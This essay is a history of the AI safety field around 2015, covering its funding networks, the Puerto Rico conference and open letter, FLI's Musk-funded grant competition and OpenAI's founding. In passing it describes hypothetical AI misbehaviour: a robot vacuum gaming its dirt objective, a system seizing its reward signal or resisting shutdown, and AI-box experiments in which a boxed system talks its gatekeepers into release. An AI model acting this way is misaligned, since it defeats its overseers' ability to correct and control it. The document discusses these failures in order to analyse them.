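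This network made it easy to start new projects. A new institute could borrow a manager, find advisers in a week and learn from other people's mistakes. It also meant that the people assessing the field mostly worked in it. Critch recommended that donors give to CFAR first and MIRI second, though he had chosen to work at MIRI and had had some influence over both for years. He disclosed this and warned that he might be wrong to rank them above the Oxford groups, which he knew less well. Farquhar got help with his figures from Critch, Bowerman of FHI and Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI. Only insiders knew the numbers, and outsiders had no easy way to check them.

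Budgets are hard to add up because grants passed between organisations in the same network. Musk and Open Philanthropy gave money to FLI, which made a grant to Oxford that the strategy centre then spent. One donation could appear in the accounts of two organisations, or three if the donor was a foundation. Farquhar listed the centre under FHI to avoid counting such money more than once, but admitted that with so much regranting he might not have succeeded everywhere.

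The network may also look tighter than it was because of how Critch drew it. He visited three places and described the groups he found there. Even among these, he thought distance weakened the ties between the Oxford policy groups and the Berkeley organisations. *The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources* calls Critch's map the most useful of three attempts, after a directory by GCRI and a list by Stuart Armstrong of FHI. It also criticises the map for ignoring organisations that want to prevent the same disasters but see the risks differently. Gaensbauer partly defends the map on the grounds that groups working on other existential risks had no comparable organised network, so a map of the field came out as a map of AI safety.

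GCRI received very little of the new money for AI, about $40,000 in 2016 by Farquhar's estimate. In Jehn and colleagues' ranking of authors by number of publications, its director, Seth Baum, ties for first with David Denkenberger, who specializes in feeding people after a catastrophe. Baum had published more on global catastrophe than anyone at FHI, CSER or MIRI, but he worked outside the three places where Critch looked.

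## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter, January 2015

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where about 80 people discussed the future of AI. They included well-known AI researchers, the founders of DeepMind and staff from the main institutes that studied existential risk. Within days, many of them had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 11,000 people eventually signed it, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, though some of them did not share the institutes' fears.

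### Who came to San Juan

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee. Four worked for Google: Peter Norvig, its director of research, and DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Eric Horvitz worked for Microsoft. The other six were professors, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and FLI's president, Max Tegmark. Nobody on the committee came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so the invitation came largely from the AI researchers' own colleagues. Jaan Tallinn paid for the meeting, according to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped FLI organise it.

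FLI named 79 people in the group photograph. At least ten of them worked for Google or DeepMind, including Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI at the end of the year. FHI sent six people and MIRI four. Counting the staff and volunteers of CSER and FLI, the risk institutes made up about a quarter of the group. The biographies in Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) show that the rest included university computer scientists, economists, venture capitalists, a moral psychologist and a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission.

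To encourage candour, FLI admitted no journalists and allowed nobody to share another person's statements without permission. As a result, there is no public record of who disagreed with whom. Many speakers later posted their slides, according to FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015).

Superintelligence was the subject of one session among several. On Saturday morning, four speakers introduced AI and the law, AI and the economy, the prospects for human-level AI, and its long-term future. The afternoon session covered jobs and economic growth. On Sunday morning, Hassabis and others discussed how and when someone might build human-level AI. The organisers asked them to leave questions about machines' goals until the four o'clock session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Nick Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and Bart Selman of Cornell spoke at that session, and Legg and MIRI's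 Eliezer Yudkowsky were among the panellists. Both full days included two hours after lunch for the beach and informal discussion. Monday's sessions covered law and ethics.

Nate Soares, then a researcher at MIRI, had expected to spend the weekend answering objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. He wrote that July, in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), that he instead found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that there were many challenges ahead. He predicted that some people would come to see the conference as the birthplace of AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that match human interests. By then Soares was MIRI's director, and his post appeared the day before the institute's summer fundraiser, so he had reason to present the year as a turning point. But some of the changes he listed are easy to check, such as Russell and Selman becoming official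 advisers to MIRI and AI's main scientific society holding its first workshop on safety and ethics.

Other accounts were similar. In FLI's review of its year, *2015*, Conn (2015) recalled that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the letter by the end. The Future of Humanity Institute welcomed the new acceptance of work it had promoted for years. All these accounts come from institutes that wanted the meeting to succeed. The confidentiality rule allowed guests to publish their own views, so the lack of public complaints is some evidence that the mood was friendly. It is weaker evidence that guests agreed about superintelligence, because they could have valued the talks on jobs or liability and ignored the rest.

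### The letter and its research priorities

Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a short, mildly worded open letter. The signatories observe that AI is making steady progress and could bring huge benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty. They recommend more research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, and write that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence", and the closest it comes to a warning is the phrase "avoiding potential pitfalls". The signatories did not promise money or accept any limit on their own work.

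The details were in an attached document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Daniel Dewey was one of FHI's first technical researchers. Hassabis, Horvitz and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, were among many who commented on drafts. The document begins with the near future: how automation will affect wages, who is liable when a driverless car crashes, and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work. It then divides the technical research into four topics and uses the same four for the distant future.

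| Topic | What it asks | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its formal requirements? | Proving that a driverless car's software obeys its rules | Proving the same of a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity | Were those the right requirements? | Finding instructions that lead to unwanted behaviour | Giving a powerful system human values |
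| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Protecting AI systems from hackers | Confining a system that may itself be hostile |
| Control | Can people correct it once it is running? | Passing control between a car and its driver | Building a system that does not resist being switched off |

The difference between verification and validity explains why a mathematical proof is not enough to make a system safe. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Suppose ψ requires a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible. The robot can satisfy this by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The requirement should have been a clean floor,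 which is what the owner wanted. Further proofs cannot solve this problem, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

Both problems become harder with more capable machines. A system that improves itself needs some way to establish that its successor is reliable, but Gödel's incompleteness theorems prevent a powerful formal system from proving this about a similar system in the obvious way. Writing down what people value is also much harder than describing a clean floor. Current methods could not even translate the law literally into a machine's goals, and such a translation would work badly because lawmakers rely on people to interpret the law with common sense. A clever enough system that is rewarded for good behaviour may seize control of the reward signal. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggested having machines infer what people want from their behaviour,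 a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

The section on long-term control comes closest to Bostrom's argument, and repeats his claim that a machine with almost any task has reasons to collect resources and to resist being switched off. MIRI's researchers called a system without this resistance "corrigible", and the document describes work on such systems as useful and feasible. According to Soares, MIRI had written six papers on its research programme to prepare for the conference. The document cites them extensively.

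That section mentions superintelligence by name only at the end, in about half a page. Most of the passage quotes the AAAI panel's 2009 report, including its scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and the plan for Stanford's hundred-year study, both respectable sources. The drafters added only brief remarks that past projects had considered research on the subject potentially valuable, and that future work could build on MIRI's or criticise it.

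This arrangement let people with very different concerns support the same programme. An engineer who checked software for cars and a philosopher who worried about extinction could both find their work under "verification" or "control". Grouping them was also justified, because the vacuum cleaner and the paperclip maximiser fail for the same reason. But the drafters did not rank the topics or suggest how to divide money among them, so someone could support every sentence and still think that nobody should spend anything on superintelligence for fifty years.

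To justify the long-term research, the drafters compared it to home insurance. Homeowners buy insurance even though a fire is unlikely, and the drafters argued that a "non-negligible" chance of someone building AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks likewise justified a modest amount of safety research. They added that experts have been badly wrong about what is impossible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and in 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge". These examples are a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that advanced AI will never arrive, though an equally long list could be made of inventions that experts expected and never got. The insurance comparison supports a modest budget, which was all the drafters asked for, but it doesn't show how large that budget should be. Insurers know roughly how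 often houses burn down, and a policy pays out when one does, but nobody in 2015 knew how likely such AI was or whether the research would help.

### Who signed, and what a signature meant

By 11 January more than 70 people had signed, as CSER reported in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The names FLI later highlighted include many from AI developers and other technology companies:

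- From DeepMind, all three founders and the researchers Laurent Orseau and Tom Schaul
- From elsewhere in Google, Norvig, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who also worked at the University of Toronto
- From Facebook, Yann LeCun, the head of its AI laboratory
- From Microsoft, Horvitz and Christopher Bishop

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal signed too. He, Hinton and LeCun were the best-known pioneers of deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress. None of the three appears in FLI's photograph or biographies of participants, and neither do Norvig or Horvitz, so support for the letter extended well beyond the people who attended the San Juan conference.

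The total number of signatures means much less than these names, because anyone could sign on FLI's website. Gizmodo's writer did so while reporting on the letter. *AI Magazine* counted nearly 7,000 signatories, including artists, film-makers and health-care workers, in an editor's note to a reprint of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Future of Life Institute (2016) confirmed email addresses, filtered out spam and duplicates, and had a staff member or volunteer review each name. These checks can show that a signatory exists, but not that they know anything about AI or have read the attached document.

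GiveWell paused its investigation of AI risk when it heard about the conference, and sent someone to attend. In its August 2015 review, it was unsure how many of the experts who signed the letter thought they were supporting research on the loss of control of advanced AI. If many did, GiveWell reasoned, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, they had signed a letter linked to a document that discussed the problem, and GiveWell knew of no public disclaimer from them. That suggested they had not thought much about it. The people best placed to examine the danger might then be failing to do so, and GiveWell also considered that a reason to be concerned and to invest in preparing for it.

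The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. Experts' failure to study a danger means that nobody can assume they looked into it and found nothing to worry about, but it does not make the danger more likely. Karnofsky had relied on that assumption in 2012, so it was reasonable for GiveWell to become more worried. Still, the natural response to an unexamined question is to pay somebody to examine it, which costs far less than preparing for the worst answer.

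GiveWell also overlooked a third possibility, that a signatory might have thought about loss of control, judged it remote, and signed because the rest of the programme was useful. An open letter has no place for such a reservation, so signatories' silence is weak evidence of their views. In March, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) had already quoted two signatories who objected to the alarm. Bengio feared that talk of extreme danger would confuse the public and put off students and investors, and that "crazy people" who believed it might attack researchers. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, wanted researchers to teach the public the difference "between Hollywood and reality". George had spoken at the conference and commented on the research priorities, so he almost certainly knew what they contained when he signed.

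So some of the experts who signed were supporting little more than research on making AI reliable. Their signatures still helped the institutes, because researchers who applied for money to study safety, or mentioned it to a head of department, could now point to a list of respected colleagues who considered it a proper part of AI. FLI could soon fund such researchers itself, because Musk donated $10 million for a grant competition.

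A second FLI letter, published that July, called on governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Hassabis, LeCun, Norvig and Horvitz. Because it made one specific request, a signature on it is much clearer evidence of what the signatory believed than a signature on the January letter.

### The sceptics

Many reporters presented the January letter as a warning. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter "remarkably even-handed" and accused CNET and the BBC of misreporting it. Much of the public argument that followed was about the headlines, or about remarks by Musk and Stephen Hawking, and had little to do with the research programme. Some people called the programme "anti-AI". Its published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial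 Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), "vigorously" rejected that label.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote one of the early replies, for the website Live Science. *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) reports that he dismissed the idea of superintelligent machines enslaving or destroying people as "purely science fiction". He doubted that runaway growth in machine intelligence was possible, partly because many of the computing problems involved in human intelligence are "NP-complete". For such problems, the time that every known exact method needs can grow so quickly with the size of the problem that faster hardware soon stops helping. This is a sound objection to the idea of intelligence growing without limit, but a weaker one to the idea of machines merely surpassing people, who face the same obstacle and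 get by with approximate answers.

The most quoted sceptic was Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was now chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. *The case against killer robots* (Siegel, 2015) records his explanation, in an interview that the site Robohub shared on 27 February, of why he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil. He compared it to working on overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem centuries after people settle there but which nobody can usefully work on now. According to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), he repeated the comparison a year later at a San Francisco conference, saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

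Ng explained this view in the interview, republished as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He saw no path from the software he worked on to anything evil, and thought that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. He pointed out that the best translation systems had processed far more Chinese and English text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it, so people must learn in some other way. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

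Russell's reply to the critics of *Superintelligence*, that a badly chosen objective can do harm without any malice, also applies to the first of these reasons. Ng's timescale was far longer than the one many researchers gave in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but his point about algorithms was serious. If advanced AI worked quite differently from the systems of 2015, safety research on those systems might be wasted. The drafters could reply that people would still need to specify goals correctly and keep a system under control, whatever the algorithm. But they could not show that anyone would make progress on those problems without knowing the design.

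Ng was more worried about jobs, and expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. Jobs were the first topic in the research priorities, so he and the letter's drafters largely agreed on the most pressing near-term problem.

LeCun signed the letter, although he did not think AI would become an existential threat. City AM's *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* quotes him telling Quora users that it was not impossible, but "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He disagreed with others who had claimed that people would have to be very smart to prevent it. He thought anyone clever enough to build a superhuman machine would probably also be clever enough to avoid such a mistake.

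This disagreement is about what happens if designers take only ordinary care. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argues that a machine may resist being switched off even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. LeCun could answer that engineers would notice this in weaker machines and correct it, which is plausible if progress is gradual. But his argument also assumes that every developer will be sensible. If many companies and governments build such machines, a single careless developer might cause serious harm.

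Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, signed both the January letter and the 2015 letter on weapons, though he is often counted among the sceptics. The research priorities also cite a 1994 paper in which he and Daniel Weld argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. He could have held that view and still doubted that superintelligence was a danger.

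LeCun later called fears of extinction "preposterous" and clashed over them with Hinton and Bengio, his fellow deep learning pioneers, according to Time's *Yann LeCun*. In 2015 Bengio had worried about people who believed claims of extreme danger, but he later planned a new set of research priorities with Russell and Tegmark. The resulting statement, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), still has sections on validation, verification and control.

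## The first grant competition for AI safety, 2015

On 15 January 2015, ten days after the Puerto Rico conference ended, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for research on keeping AI beneficial. On 1 July, FLI announced 37 teams that would share about $7 million, most of it from Musk and the rest from Open Philanthropy. By Farquhar's estimate, the whole field of AI safety spent $3.28 million in 2015. Musk's pledge was three times that amount and nearly six times what the field had spent in 2014. The competition drew established computer scientists into the field, but some of them may have used the money to continue research they were already doing.

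### From the pledge to the awards

Musk gave the open letter as his reason for donating. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Siegel (2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Some signatories would have put it less strongly. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

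FLI published its call for proposals the same month. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), FLI offered about $6 million to universities and other non-profit institutions for projects of up to three years, and kept the rest of the gift for later rounds. Small groups could apply for "project grants" of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. "Centre grants" of up to $1.5 million would pay for a new research centre on AI policy. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20 per cent on policy, 15 per cent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent on education.

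Applicants had to propose ways of making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), who helped FLI run the competition, compared AI research to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer tries to make the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it does not blow up (Vanian 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*). FLI gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI far surpassed its current abilities, though work on near-term problems qualified if it looked like a step toward such research. FLI also wanted projects that ordinary funders, such as the US National Science Foundation, would be unlikely to support.

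Applicants for project grants had to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV by 1 March. About 300 did so, asking for about $100 million in total (Tegmark 2015, *AI grant results*). Reviewers invited the best 75 or so to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. The review panel made its final choices in late June.

About 12 per cent of the applicants won a grant, and roughly half of those who reached the second round were successful. The grants covered only about 6 per cent of the money requested. The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the requests at $105 million and lists awards that add up to $6.70 million. It also gives the total awarded as $7.1 million, which is close to all the money available for the round but still less than 7 per cent of the requests.

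The two rates differ because the average project grant was $149,000, while the average request was about $350,000. After the first round, FLI told the finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although it had originally given that sum as the approximate minimum. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less than $100,000.

### What the money paid for

Sorted by their titles, the awards were more technical than FLI had planned, and education received less than half its expected share.

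| Type of award | Number | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical projects | 25 | $4.03m | 60% |
| Projects on policy, law, ethics and economics | 7 | $0.72m | 11% |
| Oxford–Cambridge strategy centre | 1 | $1.50m | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45m | 7% |
| Total | 37 | $6.70m | 100% |

Several technical projects aimed to teach machines what people want. Stuart Russell received $342,727, the largest project grant, for work on aligning a machine's values with human ones. Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to study how a program could infer people's preferences by watching them. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want, so a program that watched someone put off a tax return for weeks might conclude that the person did not care about filing it. Evans wanted methods that account for procrastination, impulsiveness and poor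 planning.

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the main professional society for AI, received $200,000 to study what he called "unknown unknowns", situations a system's designers never anticipated. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Dietterich wanted a system to notice when the world had changed in an unexpected way, rule out any action that might be unsafe, and then choose the most useful of the rest. If it was too unsure, it would ask a person for help.

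The reviewers also supported rival approaches to the same problem. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received $250,000 to work on mathematical foundations for safe AI and on simple models of machines that let their programmers correct them. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA received $196,650 for a project on self-improving machines. According to the project summary in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, proofs about such machines depend on unrealistic assumptions about the world. Steunebrink proposed that a machine should instead make many small, reversible changes to itself and keep only those that worked well in practice.

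Among the legal and ethical projects, Peter Asaro of the New School in New York received $116,974 to study who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm that its makers could not have predicted. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University received $200,000 to build a system that could make plausible moral judgements. Most AI systems that made decisions based them only on the consequences, and Conitzer's team wanted theirs to take account of rights, promises and motives as well.

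The largest award by far was $1.5 million to Nick Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy, which FHI would run with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. In its call for proposals, FLI had asked for a centre to compare possible AI policies, for example by whether anyone could enforce them or check that developers complied, and to forecast how AI would develop under each. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) valued the grant at £1 million and said it would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people.

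Other awards were much smaller. AI Impacts, a small forecasting project, received $49,310. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant from FHI would be enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

About a third of the money went to organisations that already belonged to the existential risk community, mainly because of the grant for the Oxford centre. Some winners also had ties to FLI. Russell and Francesca Rossi of the University of Padua, who received the two largest project grants, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, and Dewey worked at FHI, which won the centre grant. These ties are weak evidence of favouritism, because Russell and Rossi were leading figures in AI and a panel of outside experts ranked the proposals. But the reviews and rejected proposals are confidential, so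 outsiders cannot check whether the selection was fair.

### Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy followed the competition from the beginning, in case there were more good proposals than Musk's money could pay for. After the first round, its staff decided there were. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and after attending the panel's final meeting they settled on $1,186,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). This was enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

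FLI had to spend Musk's gift at $2 million a year for three years, and the grant also made this easier. If the panel had filled the first year's $2 million with a mixture of one-year and three-year projects, part of the money for the second and third years would have had no use once the one-year projects ended. Open Philanthropy's money had no such limit and could go to short projects. Howie Lempel, who managed the grant for the foundation, also helped redesign about ten budgets, and many teams agreed to spread their work over a longer period.

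About eight of the 37 winning projects were below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Its grant comes to $148,000 for each of these eight, almost exactly the average project grant. But the panel might have funded some of them anyway by giving other teams less.

The foundation also gained some influence over the selection when its scientific adviser, Dario Amodei, joined the review panel. Amodei argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to fail in the first round, and ten of them advanced. Four of the ten won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

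If that is right, the first round was not very good at identifying the best proposals. Four of these ten succeeded, compared with about half of the other finalists, and the numbers are too small for the difference to mean much. The reviewers had nearly rejected the ten based on summaries no longer than a page, so they had probably turned away others that were just as good.

Open Philanthropy's involvement may therefore have decided eight to twelve of the awards, or between a fifth and a third of the total, depending on how many of Amodei's four were also among the eight below the line. Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the money.

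Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result but frank about what had gone wrong. FLI was asking it for money while advising it on the quality of the proposals, and Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's figures had led it to expect. Some applicants did not know what research was eligible, and others were unsure how to handle the 15 per cent cap on university overheads. Several considered withdrawing because the grants were small for the work a full proposal required. Some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn, possibly for the same reason, and Open Philanthropy thought this might explain why there was so little on deep learning. Only one of the 37 winning titles mentions deep networks.

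It also disclosed many personal connections. Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the grant decision. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, and one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy.

### The 2017 evaluation

A year and a half after the projects started, the foundation assessed the results in Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Most of the judgements came from Lempel and from Dewey, who had since joined Open Philanthropy to run its work on AI risk. Both were assessing a competition they had helped to organise. They had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in their ratings:

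- Four projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine more were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have paid for them itself, and would probably not have happened without the competition.
- Six were about policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded these, and some of them might have gone ahead anyway.
- Eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who were somewhat likely to have done similar work without the grant.
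- Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme, which Open Philanthropy also came to support directly and considered valuable.

Of the eight projects that had been below the funding line, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

FLI reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, just over one per team, and that the recipients had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The workshop figure is hard to interpret because it includes events that recipients only attended. In July 2018, almost three years into the projects, FLI still put the number of papers at "over 40" (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). Either the recipients had published very little in the meantime or, more likely, nobody had updated the count.

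The low cost of the projects surprised Open Philanthropy. Many of them lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost. This was partly because FLI had advised finalists to ask for less than $100,000. It is unclear what a team could do with so little, since a professor would need other money to hire anyone for a new project.

Some teams may not have started anything new. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but continued research the applicants would have done anyway. The competition's rules made such relabelling easy because, as a rule of thumb, any project focused on making AI more robust or beneficial was eligible. That could cover a good deal of ordinary research on checking software or estimating a program's uncertainty. Finalists had to explain how the proposal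 fitted into their existing research, but a close fit could mean that they were well qualified or that the work was not new.

The publication count does not show how much of the funded work was new, because a relabelled project also produces papers, probably sooner than a new one. Open Philanthropy did not name projects, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, and did not estimate how common relabelling was. Some relabelled work may still have been useful. A researcher who already studied how programs detect their own errors could have learned something relevant to advanced AI, and might have started thinking about safety because of the grant. But in that case FLI would have paid for much less additional research than the list of awards suggests.

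There is a similar doubt about the eight grants to effective altruists, since the recipients already believed in the work and might have found another way to do it. This doubt is weaker for the poorest groups. AI Impacts could pay its part-time researcher for the extra year only because of FLI's grant, so the money let it do more work, even if the project would have survived without it.

### What the competition achieved

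The best argument for the competition is that it paid for research that would not otherwise have happened. If Lempel and Dewey were right, this was true of at least nine projects, and perhaps of some of the four they rated highest. These thirteen make up about a third of the awards. This is a respectable result for a first attempt in a new field, though it depends on the rough impressions of two people who were involved.

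Like the open letter, the competition made AI safety more respectable among academics. Besides Dietterich, the winners included Rossi, the president of the main international AI conference, and Manuela Veloso, a past president of Dietterich's society. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes all three in support of the programme. They were praising a donor who had just given them money, but they could have accepted it without endorsing the programme publicly.

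The number of applications is weaker evidence of interest, because academics apply for grants all the time and this one initially required only a page of text. The 300 applications do show that many researchers were willing to connect their work with AI safety if someone paid them, which was encouraging for a field that had been almost entirely outside universities. Open Philanthropy had worried that rejecting good applicants would put them off the subject, and about 260 applicants received nothing.

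It is less clear whether the competition influenced government funding. The National Science Foundation later included some wording similar to FLI's in a call for proposals, at Russell's suggestion. The official in charge had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, so the letter probably influenced this more than the competition did. Open Philanthropy also thought that a US military research programme on "explainable" AI might be connected with the publicity around the grants, but had no specific evidence.

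Lempel concluded that taking part had been worth the money Open Philanthropy spent, but was less sure that it had been worth his time. The foundation thought its grant had probably added little to the wider benefits, because the competition would have gone ahead without it. Open Philanthropy says it later gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to help run a further call for proposals.

### How much of the $10 million reached researchers

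FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on the areas that proved most promising. It launched a second competition in December 2017 and limited it to artificial general intelligence, because it now considered research on near-term safety "more firmly established", according to the *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018). FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records that 181 teams asked for $47 million and ten of them shared $2 million. Competition was fiercer than in 2015, with under 6 per cent of teams funded and about 4 per cent of the requested money awarded. Only two of the original winners, Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford, won again.

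Conn confirms that both rounds came out of the original pledge. Musk's share of the first round was at most $6 million. It may have been as little as $5.3 million, because FLI now gives the total awarded in 2015 as $6.5 million, and Open Philanthropy paid $1.2 million of that. Across both rounds, between $7.3 million and $8 million of Musk's money went to research teams.

What happened to the rest is unclear. In January 2019 The Guardian reported that Max Tegmark had received $9 million from Musk for research at the institute (reposted by Socialism or Your Money Back, 2019). VICE World News later listed a $10 million donation in 2015, which may only repeat the pledged amount. The institute's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show total contributions but not the amount from each donor. They may also leave out some grants, because FLI used a donor-advised fund,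 an account at another charity that pays recipients on the donor's advice. For example, FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015, but its tax filing shows only $1.7 million.

FLI probably didn't award a third round of grants from the pledge, since its filings show that its expenses fell from $3.0 million in 2018 to $1.3 million in 2019 and $0.5 million in 2020. Musk therefore seems to have paid at least nine tenths of what he promised, and about three quarters of the promised sum demonstrably went to the winners of the two competitions.

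The Musk Foundation gave FLI another $4 million in 2021, when Musk was still an FLI adviser, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022). FLI has since stopped accepting money from AI developers, and its *Finances* lists Musk's company, SpaceXAI, among the developers whose money it would refuse.

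## OpenAI, Anthropic and the move of researchers into companies, 2015 to 2021

In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of AI researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that aimed to build advanced AI and spread its benefits widely. Altman and Musk agreed with much of what the existential risk institutes said about the danger of AI, but concluded that they should build the technology themselves before Google did. Over the next five years, OpenAI and DeepMind hired several of the institutes' researchers, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and some of OpenAI's staff left to found a rival company, Anthropic.

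### Altman, Musk and the fear of Google

Early in 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote two blog posts about AI. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Like Bostrom, he did not expect the machine to be malicious, but he thought it might get rid of people because they were in its way, much as people wash bacteria off their hands.

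Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked governments to regulate the development of such machines. The post appeared in the first week of March, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). He wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do, without revealing how they worked. Past a certain point, he suggested, developers might have to use computers with no network connection, and a person might have to approve each round of self-improvement. He doubted that such rules would prevent anything except accidents, because people would always be the weak link. His example was the AI-in-a-box experiments, like those in which Yudkowsky had persuaded his gatekeepers to let him out. He thanked Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and "especially" Dario Amodei for reading drafts, so people close to the institutes were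 advising him months before OpenAI existed.

By May Altman had a more ambitious plan. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects his emails to Musk, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts about the dispute. Both sides had reasons to release messages selectively, but those from 2015 are still better evidence of the founders' motives than anything they said after they fell out.

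On 25 May Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn as much as they might at a successful start-up. In June he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement" and having five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money financed Open Philanthropy. Altman was also preparing a public letter on regulation but suggested holding it back until the laboratory was under way, and Musk replied that he agreed "on all".

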